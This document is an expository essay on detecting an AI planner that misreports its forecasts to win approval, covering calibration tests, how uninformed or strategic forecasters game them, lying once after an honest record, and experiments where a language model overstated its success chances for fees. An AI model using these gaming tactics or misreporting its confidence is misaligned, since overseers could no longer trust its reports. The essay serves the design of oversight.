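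If a planner disagrees with outside forecasters because its plan is brilliant, its forecast will usually be narrower than theirs. For example, it might forecast 20 losses with a narrow range while they forecast 60 with a wide one. This exposes the planner to a large penalty if it is wrong. A forecast broader than the outsiders' better fits a hidden aim, because it limits that penalty. A confident planner may still be mistaken or lying, so a narrow forecast isn't enough to justify approval.

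Comparing forecasts with outcomes can eventually show which forecaster was better informed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative testing of experts*, prove that a simple test can always identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, although a lone expert who knows nothing can pass any test by forecasting strategically. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* proposes checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast the others gave. For example, reviewers could collect the cases in which the planner said 20% and the outsider said 60%, and count how often the event happened. But these comparisons are reliable only if at least one forecaster is informed. *Manipulability of comparative tests* shows that uninformed experts can, without coordinating, produce false forecasts that are likely to pass. With a new kind of plan, both the planner and the outsiders may be uninformed.

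Sending the disagreement to human reviewers doesn't settle it either, since they needed help judging the plan in the first place. But they can narrow the question by asking every system to forecast each step. At Vicksburg, the forecasts might have agreed about the river crossing and differed only on whether the army could manage without its supply lines. A staff that couldn't judge the whole campaign might still have been able to investigate that one claim, or send a small force to test it.

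## How many checkpoints does it take to tell a false forecast from bad luck?

Exposing a small lie about a yes-or-no event can take more than a hundred checkpoints, but one checkpoint may expose a large lie in a forecast that gives a narrow range of losses.

Suppose the planner says at every checkpoint that there is a 20% chance of a setback, but the true chance is 30%. An honest planner can have a run of bad luck, so the reviewers first have to decide how often they are willing to accuse one wrongly. Say that they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching the lie. A handbook page written for factory inspectors, NIST's *Sample sizes required*, gives the number of independent results they need:

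$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 .$$

Here $p_0$ is the stated chance and $p_1$ is the true one. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%.

| True chance, if the planner says 20% | Checkpoints needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 419 |
| 30% | 109 |
| 40% | 29 |
| 60% | 8 |

The formula divides by the square of the lie's size, so halving the lie roughly quadruples the number of checkpoints needed to detect it. The last row is only approximate, because NIST advises using the normal curve only when at least five setbacks are expected, which would take 25 checkpoints here. An exact calculation gives ten checkpoints, with an alarm at five or more setbacks. This test wrongly flags an honest planner 3.3% of the time and correctly flags the lying one 83% of the time.

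A 30-day operation has three checkpoints. To keep false alarms below 5%, the reviewers can raise the alarm only if there are setbacks at all three. They would then catch the planner 22% of the time if the true chance of a setback at each checkpoint is 60%, and less than 3% of the time if it is 30%.

Even with enough checkpoints, most alarms may be false. If one planner in a hundred is lying, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a liar will flag about six honest planners for every liar it catches.

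### Checkpoints that share a cause

The formula assumes that the results are independent, but a single storm or a capable enemy general can cause setbacks on days 10, 20 and 30. Suppose that one shared cause decides all three results in half of all campaigns, and that the results are independent in the other half. An honest planner that correctly forecasts a 20% chance of a setback at each checkpoint will then see three setbacks in about 10% of campaigns, instead of 0.8%. The three checkpoints give only as much information about how often setbacks happen as 1.5 independent ones. Catching a planner that lies about whether the chance is 20% or 30% would therefore take about 73 such campaigns, compared with 37 if the checkpoints were independent.

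The reviewers can avoid the extra false alarms by testing the conditional probabilities in the planner's joint forecast. An honest planner that expects bad weather to last will say that a setback on day 10 makes another on day 20 more likely, so the second setback will count for less against it. This doesn't give the reviewers any more checkpoints, though.

### Why a specific forecast helps more than repetition

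Reviewers learn much more from counting lost vehicles than from recording only whether there was a setback. In the running example, the deceptive planner loses 40 vehicles by day 10. That is four standard deviations above the narrow forecast, which expects 20 losses with a standard deviation of 5. A broad forecast might also expect 20 losses but with a standard deviation of 20. The actual loss would then be only one standard deviation above the forecast, and a loss at least that heavy would happen by chance 16% of the time.

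With the narrow forecast, the reviewers would catch the lie about 99% of the time from a single checkpoint, at a 5% false alarm rate. With the broad forecast, they would need four independent checkpoints, each with about 20 more losses than forecast, for an 80% chance of catching it.

The difference is even clearer if the reviewers start out believing that one planner in a hundred is deceptive in this way. A loss of 40 is about 3,000 times as likely from the deceptive planner as from an honest one with the narrow forecast, so it raises the reviewers' probability that the planner is deceptive from 1% to 97%. If the honest planner has the broad forecast instead, the loss is less than 7 times as likely from the deceptive planner, and the probability rises only to 6%.

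The 97% depends on the bell curve being accurate far from its centre, where forecasts are least reliable. If one honest operation in 50 meets a surprise that makes any loss from 0 to 200 equally likely, the figure drops to about 86%, which would justify investigating the planner but not concluding that it lied.

Reviewers would lose this information if they recorded only whether losses exceeded 22. An honest planner expects losses above 22 about 30% of the time, so reviewers would need to see three such results in a row before luck became an unlikely explanation.

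### Forecasters who know nothing can pass

A planner could pass reviewers' calibration checks over many operations and still misreport the setbacks it expects. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the future can be calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random.

A weather forecaster could do this by choosing randomly between two nearby figures. Suppose that it has rained on three more days than forecast when the forecaster said 40%, and on three fewer when it said 50%. Today the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between the two figures. If it rains, the record improves by 0.5 if the forecaster said 50% and worsens by 0.6 if it said 40%. If it stays dry, the record improves by 0.4 if the forecaster said 40% and worsens by 0.5 if it said 50%. On average, the record worsens by only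 0.05 whether or not it rains, and by less if the two figures are closer together. This works because the weather can't depend on the coin. Without the coin, the method would fail if it rained whenever the forecast was low and stayed dry whenever the forecast was high.

Designing a more sophisticated test doesn't solve the problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that accepts forecasters who report the true probabilities, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature.

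1. If the forecaster knew the odds with which nature picks the outcomes, it could announce them. A test that accepts the truth 95% of the time would then accept this forecaster 95% of the time.
2. By a result called the minimax theorem, a player in such a game who can randomise loses practically nothing by having to move without knowing the opponent's odds.
3. So there is some random way of choosing forecasts that passes about 95% of the time, whatever nature does.

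With three yes-or-no checkpoints, the forecaster can avoid rejection without randomising, by forecasting 50% each time. This gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of 12.5%. A test that rejected even one of those sequences would wrongly reject an honest forecaster whose 50% forecasts were correct at least 12.5% of the time. A test limited to 5% false alarms therefore can't reject this forecast, whichever sequence occurs.

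Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, show that with finite data the problem remains even if the tester knows a lot about how the outcomes arise, for instance that their order doesn't matter. They also note that these theorems prove a cheating method exists but don't provide a way to construct it. The method may be very hard to carry out. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving computationally hard problems.

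### A test that can't be gamed, and its price

In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that accepts the true probabilities and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. For any random method the forecaster uses, there are sequences of outcomes on which the method is certain to fail.

The forecaster must submit a complete theory at the start, giving a probability for every event after every possible history, including histories that never happen. The basic version of the test needs infinitely many outcomes to reach a verdict. Another version can reject a theory after finitely many, but there is no fixed date by which a theory is finally accepted. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they don't recommend using the test.

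The first requirement is easy to meet, because the joint forecast for days 10, 20 and 30 is a complete theory of what will happen at the three checkpoints. The requirement that the test have no deadline is the obstacle. Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that an ignorant forecaster can game any test that makes each acceptance after a finite number of outcomes, even if the test uses the complete theory. This includes any test that ends on day 30.

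A contract might succeed where a test fails. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, study one that pays the forecaster a fee, asks it to name the least likely outcome, and fines it if that outcome happens. A real expert can investigate before answering and so lower its risk of a fine. With the right fee and fine, every expert accepts the contract, and a charlatan with certain beliefs turns it down. No contract can make charlatans refuse whatever they believe. (With a rival forecaster to compare against, a contract can screen out uninformed experts who fear the worst on the evidence of a single outcome, as Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, show.)

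### What carries over to a planner that knows a great deal

All these results are about distinguishing informed forecasters from uninformed ones. The deceptive planner knows more about its operation than anyone else, so it would pass even a perfect test of expertise.

A planner can use any trick available to an ignorant forecaster, so passing a calibration test doesn't prove that it is informed or honest. But these tricks work by choosing whatever forecasts will pass the test, and those may not be the forecasts that get its plan approved. The theorems don't show that a planner can still pass if it always forecasts 20 losses within a narrow range and loses 40 every time.

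*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies the more relevant case of an expert who knows the true probabilities and wants to influence a decision. In each period the decision-maker checks the expert's record. If the record is calibrated, the decision-maker believes the new forecast and acts on it. Otherwise, the expert is penalized. When the penalty is large, the expert does best to stay calibrated in the long run. It can still mislead by merging cases with different probabilities and announcing their average, but not by exaggerating. If the true chance of rain is always either 20% or 80%, forecasts of 40% and 60% can pass, but forecasts of 0% and 100% will fail.

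Merging is enough to get bad plans approved. Suppose that half of a planner's operations have a 10% chance of failing and the other half have a 50% chance, and that the reviewers approve anything with a chance of 30% or less. An honest planner would get half of its operations approved. A planner that says 30% every time gets all of them approved, and 30% of them fail, exactly as it said. Jain and Perchet find that knowledge makes this kind of gaming more profitable, because an expert has to know which cases are which in order to merge them to its advantage. (In their model the decisions don't affect the outcomes, which makes the expert's position simpler than a military planner's.)

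A Brier score penalises merging by raising the planner's average penalty from 0.17 to 0.21. But an honest planner that couldn't tell the two kinds of operation apart would also get 0.21. The reviewers have a better chance of detecting the deception if they can sort the operations themselves, for example by whether the force had to cross a river. If the risky operations all involved crossings, about 35 of those operations would be enough to show that their true chance of a setback was 50% and not 30%.

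### Checking the forecast while the operation runs

Reviewers won't wait for a hundred results before looking at any of them. But *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) explains that ordinary tests are valid only if the tester fixes the evaluation period in advance. Each extra look is another chance to mistake bad luck for a lie. If reviewers applied a 5% test after each of ten checkpoints, they would have about an 8% chance of accusing an honest planner that gave a 20% chance of a setback each time. In a simulation from *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), common tests of which forecaster is better had error rates of up to 15% when the tester could stop at will.

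Arnold and colleagues instead use e-values, which are easiest to understand as the winnings from a bet. The reviewers start with one imaginary point. Before each checkpoint, they bet against the planner's forecast at odds that would be fair if the forecast were true. If the planner is honest, they can't expect to gain points, and by Ville's inequality the chance that their total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. They can therefore check after every result and raise the alarm if the total reaches 20.

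Suppose the planner reports a 20% chance of a setback at each checkpoint and the reviewers suspect 60%. They can place a bet that multiplies their holding by 3 after a setback ($0.6/0.2$) and by 0.5 otherwise ($0.4/0.8$). The bet is fair if the planner is right, because $0.2\times3+0.8\times0.5=1$. Three setbacks in a row raise their holding from 1 to 27, which is enough to trigger the alarm. If the true chance is 60%, the alarm comes after about nine checkpoints on average. If the true chance is 30% and the reviewers bet on 30%, it comes after roughly 110.

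Being able to check the results at any time makes the betting test somewhat weaker. By the tenth checkpoint, it has caught the planner with the 60% chance 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the test run only once, at the end.

Forecasts that reach further ahead need a stricter rule, because their periods overlap and one event can spoil several of them. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes a rule with a higher threshold. For forecasts made three checkpoints ahead, the reviewers would run three separate bets in rotation and raise the alarm when the average of the bets' highest values reached about 60.

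Grob and colleagues applied e-values to forecasts of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They found that forecasts failed in distinct episodes. One family of models was overconfident, and its forecasts failed badly in the United States during the financial crisis and in the euro area during the surge in prices after the pandemic. A test on the whole record can miss such episodes, because forecasts that are too low in one period can cancel out forecasts that are too high in another.

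### One decisive lie after a good record

A planner with a hidden aim may need to lie only once, so it can forecast honestly for years while it waits for the operation that gives it what it wants. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this choice. When others can't be sure of someone's motives, that person benefits from building a reputation by providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from taking advantage of it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in such models one party usually builds trust early and later exploits it, which destroys the trust.

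Suppose each future approval is worth one point to the planner, and it gets no more approvals once a lie is exposed. It will lie when the gain exceeds the number of operations it still expects to run. With ten operations to come, it would tell a lie worth twelve points but not one worth five. With three to come, it would tell both. It therefore lies in the most important operations and the last ones. Axelrod (1979) analysed when a state should use up a means of surprise and when it should save it for something bigger. He warned that leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents when the stakes are high.

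A good record rules out planners that lie all the time. Suppose the reviewers have one planner picked at random from 100, of which 90 are honest, nine lie in every operation and one is waiting for a chance to lie. After a long run of accurate forecasts, the reviewers can rule out the nine. The waiting planner has behaved exactly like the honest ones, so the chance that they have it has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 91.

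Relying on the record can even help the liar. Jain and Perchet give an example in which a decision-maker doesn't test the expert's calibration but learns which action has worked best after each forecast. The expert uses two forecasts, "low" and "high", correctly for the first half of the game and then swaps them. Because the old results still count, the decision-maker is slow to change its actions, and even then it responds to a mixture of the old and new meanings. The expert's average payoff is about 2.5, compared with a maximum of 2 if it had stayed calibrated.

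A running bet has the same weakness. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) notes that an e-value falls while the forecasts are calibrated. If the first ten checkpoints bring two setbacks, as expected when a 20% forecast is honest, the reviewers' point shrinks to 0.035. If the planner then starts to lie, it will take six setbacks in a row to raise the alarm, instead of the three needed at the start.

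The reviewers could start again with a full point for every operation, but each operation would then have its own 5% risk of a false alarm. Over ten independent operations, an honest planner would face up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Alternatively, the reviewers could split the original point equally among the ten operations, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. But it takes five setbacks in a row to get from a tenth of a point to 20, and an operation with three checkpoints can have at most three.

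A forecast of vehicle losses avoids this problem. If the planner forecasts 20 losses with a standard deviation of 5 and 40 vehicles are lost, a bet on 40 multiplies the stake by about 3,000. The reviewers wouldn't know to bet on 40, but they could split their tenth of a point equally among ten figures, including 40, and still have about 30 points after one checkpoint. If the planner had given a standard deviation of 20, even a whole point bet on 40 would have grown to less than 7.

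So if the reviewers insisted on a narrow forecast, they can expose a single large lie on day 10, however good the planner's record was. But the prospect of exposure on day 10 won't deter a planner that will have achieved its goal by day 9.

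## What do human organisations and current AI agents do when judged on their own forecasts?

Company managers who publish a profit forecast adjust their accounts to meet it. A language model told to maximise its fees overstated its chances of success on more than half of the tasks that, by its own estimate, it would probably fail. But AI agents also overstate their chances when they have nothing to gain, so an over-optimistic forecast from an AI planner could be a lie or an honest mistake, and the two need different remedies.

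### Managers who meet their own forecasts

The managers of a listed company are in much the same position as the planner. They forecast the year's profit, run the business that produces it, and then face investors who compare the forecast with audited accounts. In a 1999 study, Kasznik asked whether managers adjust reported profit to match their annual forecasts because they fear investor lawsuits and losing their reputation for accuracy. He predicted that they would make accounting choices that raise profit when it would otherwise fall short of the forecast and lower it when it would otherwise overshoot. He also predicted that they would do this more when they had more to lose from a miss, and thought that forecasting too high probably hurts them more than forecasting too low. He found that firms heading for a shortfall did make accounting choices that raised their reported profits.

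Accounts leave room for this because they contain estimates. Suppose a company has forecast a profit of $100 million and is heading for $96 million. It can close the gap by cutting $4 million from its estimate of the bills customers will never pay, and an auditor may well find the new estimate reasonable. The same could happen to a count of lost vehicles, even an independent one, if the counting rules left much to judgement.

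Managers can also change the business, for example by putting off maintenance until the next financial year. Among firms suspected of managing their earnings, annual results show signs of both methods, but quarterly results show signs only of accounting manipulation. This may be because changing a business takes longer than changing an estimate. If the same is true of a military operation, frequent checkpoints would make it harder for a planner to steer events, but not to distort the record.

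Closer scrutiny of the accounts can also lead managers to seek easier targets. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, managers relied less on accounting choices to meet outside analysts' forecasts and more on persuading the analysts to lower them beforehand. A department head who expects to spend $90,000 but asks for $100,000 also sets an easier target, as did Soviet managers who understated what their factories could produce. Reviewers who make the count of losses hard to falsify should therefore expect overly pessimistic forecasts, such as 30 losses from a planner that expects 20.

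### Changing the yardstick in Afghanistan

An organisation that reports on its own progress can also change the measure of success. In Afghanistan, the coalition's joint command rated how ready Afghan army and police units were, and those ratings reflected on the coalition's training of them. The US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR) audited the first rating system and recommended steps to counteract the "perverse incentives" that had come with it. The command had already introduced a new system in April 2010. By August 2011 it had changed the titles of the new system's rating levels four times, according to SIGAR.

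One change renamed the top level from "independent" to "independent with advisors". A SIGAR report quoted in a blog post, emptywheel's *SIGAR* (2013), describes the dispute that followed. In July 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, raised the concern that the new title had partly caused an increase in the number of units with the top rating. It noted that the change had also lowered, from 85% to 75%, the share of authorised personnel and equipment that a top unit needed. The command replied that renaming the level had not changed its definition.

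The training may nonetheless have been working. Between January 2012 and July 2013, the number of army units rated at the top level rose from 20 to 93, and SIGAR took the ratings from this period as a sign of some improvement. The number of unassessed units also rose, because coalition forces were leaving.

The goals for advisers at the Afghan ministries also changed. The Diplomat's *SIGAR's Advice on Afghanistan Advisers* (2018) reports an audit which found that 96% of the defence ministry's intermediate goals and 86% of the interior ministry's changed during 2015, and 28% and 58% respectively in 2016. In 2017 the coalition replaced percentage scores for each goal with a yes or no for individual tasks.

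Goals can change for good reasons in a war, and none of this proves that anyone meant to deceive. But if 96% of the goals change in a year, a reviewer can compare the year's results with only 4% of the original goals. A reviewer checking the planner's forecasts would have the same problem if the planner or its commanders could, after day 10, change what counts as a "lost" vehicle.

### A game between an AI agent and its user

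Nobody can see what a manager or an officer believed when making a forecast, but an experimenter can at least control what an AI model has been told. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses this control to test for deliberate misreporting. It begins with a mathematical model of a user who may hire an AI agent in each of two rounds.

In each round, the user has a task worth 1 point to her. Doing it herself always succeeds and costs her 0.5 points of effort. Handing it to the agent costs a fee of 0.1, and the agent may fail. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It then reports one of those two figures. The user breaks even at a 60% chance, so she would like to hand over the easy tasks and keep the hard ones. (These are the figures from the experiment, but the theory covers others.)

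The agent collects its fee whether it succeeds or fails. Unlike the forecaster in Lovén and Tarkoma's model, it loses no score for an inaccurate report, so its only reason to report accurately is the hope of a second fee.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest agent always reports the true figure, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. For an able agent, 80% of tasks are easy, compared with 20% for a less able one. The user revises her opinion on both points after the first round, but she sees whether the agent succeeded only if she gave it the task.

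### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium, which is a situation where neither side could gain by changing only its own behaviour. If the user believes that all agents report honestly, at least one agent could gain by misreporting.

1. She takes a high report as proof that the task was easy.
2. If the agent then fails, she puts it down to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time.
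3. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report 85%, collect the fee, fail, and lose none of her trust in its honesty.

In the second round, strategic agents have no later fee to protect, so they report 85% for every task. If the user thinks the agent is as likely to be honest as strategic, and as likely to be able as not, a high report still implies about a 62% chance of success, which is just enough for her to hire it. If she thinks only 30% of agents are honest, the chance is about 56%, and she does every task herself.

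In the first round, the agent's choice depends on how much a failure would damage its reputation. If the user starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is capable, she will still trust it after a failure. A strategic agent then overstates its chances of success on every hard task. The user's trust should make the agent more useful, but it also makes lying safer for the agent.

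With even odds on both points, one failure after a high report loses the agent its second fee. Overstating a hard task then guarantees the first fee but carries an 85% risk of losing the second. The agent overstates every hard task if the first fee makes up more than about 46% of what it cares about. If the first fee makes up only a quarter, the agent overstates about 65% of them. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to treating failures as bad luck, which would make overstating worthwhile again.

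### When it pays to understate

A strategic agent could also report an easy task as hard. This normally just loses it the fee. It can benefit the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one.

Let $h$ be the user's probability that the agent is honest. Let $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_H$ be the shares of easy and hard tasks for which a strategic agent reports 85%. An easy task then brings a high report with probability $h+(1-h)\sigma_E$, and a hard one with probability $(1-h)\sigma_H$. For a low report to be at least as good a sign, the second must be at least as large as the first:

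$$\sigma_H-\sigma_E \;\ge\; \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

The left side can't exceed 1, so this is impossible if the user thinks most agents are honest. When the strategic agent does understate in equilibrium, it always overstates too, reporting some hard tasks as easy and every easy task as hard.

This finding doesn't cover the planner that forecasts 30 losses while expecting 20. That planner gains because the outcome later beats its forecast, which the game doesn't reward.

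### What a language model did when it knew its true chances

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The prompt included the rules, the model's true chance of success on the task, what the user believed about the model, and the weight of each round. The model had to estimate its payoffs from each possible report before choosing one. The researchers tried 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks in each, and obtained 3,999 valid reports.

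The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks where the true chance was 15%. It almost never understated the chance, and it reported 98% of the easy tasks correctly. Poor self-knowledge can't explain the false reports, because the model had the true figures.

The prompt also told the model that it was "STRATEGIC" and should maximise its total payoff, and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore shows that the model will misreport when its instructions permit it and give it a reason to, but not how often a model would do so unprompted. In the terms used for the planner, the experiment tests an approval-seeking system whose approval prize comes from the prompt rather than from training.

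The 56% also depends on how the researchers worded the question. Across five wordings, the rate ranged from 56% to 86%, and the main results come from the wording with the lowest rate.

The model overstated less than the theory predicts. In the cases where the best strategy was to overstate every hard task, it overstated 72% of them. It seems to have underestimated the user's trust. When she was certain to accept a high report, it put the chance that she would at 68% on average, and it expected a failure to damage its reputation even where that damage would have done it no harm. A model that predicted its user more accurately might therefore lie more.

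### What the false reports cost the user

Such reports can make an agent useless, even in a single round. Suppose every agent reports as the model did, and easy and hard tasks are equally common. The user gains 0.25 points by handing over an easy task and loses 0.45 by handing over a hard one. With honest reports, she gains an average of 0.125 points per task. With the model's reports, she gains an average of 0.123 from the easy tasks but loses 0.126 on the hard ones, a net loss of 0.003 points per task.

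If she knew how the agent behaved, she would work out that a high report meant just under a 60% chance of success, and would stop hiring it. That would save her 0.003 points, but she would still lose the other 0.125 points because she could no longer tell from the reports which tasks are easy.

Arghal and colleagues do the same calculation over two rounds, with a mixture of honest and strategic agents. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to honest agents. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how strategic agents report. The experiment measured only the first round. For the second, the calculation assumes that strategic agents overstate every hard task, and about two-thirds of the loss occurs in that round.

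Greater ability among the agents reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. If all agents were strategic, a trusting user would do better without them unless at least 64% were able. Even if all were able, she would lose 36% of the potential gain. A cleverer planner could therefore be worth using despite its false forecasts, but the reviewers would still miss much of what they could have learned from honest ones.

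### Agents that misjudge themselves

AI agents make large forecasting errors even when they are not rewarded for a confident answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that the work was correct.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate for finished work |
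|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Pro did even worse when it estimated its chances before any work began, with an average of 99%.

The reviewers could catch errors this large without knowing whether the agent was lying or mistaken. Any set of forecasts that averages 77% for tasks with a 22% success rate has an average Brier penalty of at least $0.55^2$, or about 0.30. Someone who forecast 22% every time would have a penalty of 0.17. A baseline drawn from similar past tasks would therefore score better than the agent.

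Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work. Claude Opus 4.5 went from overconfident to underconfident, as its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark. An overseer could learn little from this drop, because the estimates fell nearly as much on failed attempts as on successful ones. A planner whose forecasts worsen partway through a campaign may likewise be reacting to the difficulty of the work rather than to signs of failure.

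Instructing the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points and made the models disagree more often. Without that instruction, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were right. With it, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. This is a further reason not to rely on agreement among AI systems when approving a plan.

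### Halfway through a long task

Forecast-based review relies on checkpoints, so it matters whether an agent can tell during an operation that it is going to fail. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on difficult research questions that took many web searches to answer. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Their confidence averaged 77% halfway through and fell to 65% by the end, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

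At the halfway point, the agents' confidence barely distinguished attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. This is a harder problem for reviewers than constant overconfidence, which they could correct for. Given one attempt that would succeed and one that would fail, the agent was more confident in the successful one at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Once the attempts were complete, it was more confident in the successful one 85% of the time.

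Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of attempts, and an agent's confidence in a line it later drops is weak evidence about the final answer. On programming tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting effects and agents change direction less, three of the models did better halfway through, with figures between 66% and 78%. A military operation may be closer to programming, because a planner can't undo the loss of a vehicle. But an enemy can force the planner to change direction.

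### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Training can remove much of the overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a text game about household chores. The agent made six attempts at each task and stated at every step its probability that the attempt would succeed. Hathidara scored each probability against the attempt's final result, using a form of the Brier score in most versions of the training.

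The average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent succeeded about as often as before, in roughly a fifth of its attempts.

Most of that improvement could have come from learning a single number, the share of steps that belonged to a successful attempt. That share was only 5.7%, because failed attempts run longer than successful ones. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error. The actual agent's average confidence fell towards that figure, from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

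Training also made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail, even before it saw the result of its first action. Of the statements it made in the first three steps, the most confident tenth came true 49% of the time before training and between 56% and 66% afterwards. The agent did not become measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second game, it did improve at this in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over whole attempts.

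A planner trained this way might learn that its river crossings usually go badly, but the reviewers would have little evidence that it could tell, on day 10, whether this one was failing.

Hathidara also compared six scoring formulas on recorded attempts at an online shopping task, and found no clear difference between them in how well the agent ranked its chances. One of the six, based on absolute error, isn't proper. An agent that halved all its probabilities would rank its attempts exactly as before, so we can't use this result to judge whether the stated numbers are honest or to conclude that propriety doesn't matter.

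### Separating a lie from a mistake

A forecaster's average error is its reporting gap, or misreporting, plus its misjudgement of its own chances:

$$\text{report}-\text{success rate} = (\text{report}-\text{belief}) + (\text{belief}-\text{success rate}).$$

Suppose a planner reports an 80% chance of success, believes the chance is 60%, and succeeds half the time. Its 30-point error consists of 20 points of misreporting and 10 points of misjudgement. Measurements like those of Kaddour and colleagues capture only the total error. Their agents had nothing obvious to gain from a false estimate, so poor self-knowledge is the likelier cause of their errors, though earlier training may have rewarded the models for sounding confident.

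The main experiment in *The Confidence Game* rules out misjudgement by telling the model its true chance. The reviewers could do the same with a planner in simulated exercises. They would run its plan a thousand times, show it that losses by day 10 average 40 vehicles with a standard deviation of 5, and then use its forecast to decide whether to continue the exercise. If it forecast 20, they would know that it hadn't simply misjudged the plan.

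This doesn't work in a real operation, because nobody knows the true probability. The alternative is to ask the same question with and without something at stake. Arghal and colleagues did this with mathematics questions, asking the model for an answer and its confidence once outside the game and once as part of it.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
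| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Excess confidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |

The excess doubled, but the model's stated confidence rose by only 3.5 points. Most of the change came from a fall in accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain. Clearer evidence of misreporting comes from the 200 cases in which the model, asked plainly, put its chance of being right below 60%. In the game it claimed 60% or more in 65% of them. (Some of these may be ordinary variation between one answer and the next, which an experimenter could measure by asking the plain question twice.)

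The reviewers could compare a military planner's forecasts for the same plan when they are used to decide whether the plan continues and when they have no effect on any decision. A consistent difference would suggest misreporting, but finding no difference would be weaker evidence of honesty, because a deceptive planner that recognised the comparison could give the same false forecast both times.

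### Why none of these experiments tests steering

An experiment can show outcome steering only if the agent can affect the result and gains something when the result matches its forecast. None of the four studies combines these conditions in a way that would make steering worthwhile.

| Study | Could the forecaster change the result? | What did it gain from a match? |
|---|---|---|
| Arghal and colleagues | Not in the main experiment | Only the user's trust |
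| Kaddour and colleagues | No, it could only read the code | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Nothing |
| Hathidara | Yes | A better score, but it also earned a reward for success |

The closest example is Hathidara's training. Apart from two small extra terms, its basic version gave each step one point if the attempt succeeded, plus a Brier score for the stated confidence. Combining a reward for success with a Brier score in this way removes the incentive to sabotage an operation whose success is uncertain. The agent's steady success rate agrees with the theory, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done if training had rewarded accuracy alone.

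The forecasts in these studies are also much simpler than a trajectory forecast. Each is a single probability of success, and no agent had to forecast a distribution of losses at several dates or deal with an enemy. Software tests or an answer key usually determined whether the agent had succeeded, so the agent had no register of losses to falsify. The models are older than those a military staff would choose from in late 2026.

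Researchers could test for steering directly in a simulated exercise. They would put the planner in charge of the 200 vehicles, reward it only for the accuracy of its forecast for day 10, and count how often losses matched the forecast exactly. As given earlier, the chance of an exact match is 8% for an honest planner and 84% for one that aims for 25 losses. Three or more matches in five exercises would therefore happen about 0.5% of the time with the honest planner and 97% of the time with the steering one. The researchers would still have to check the orders behind each match.
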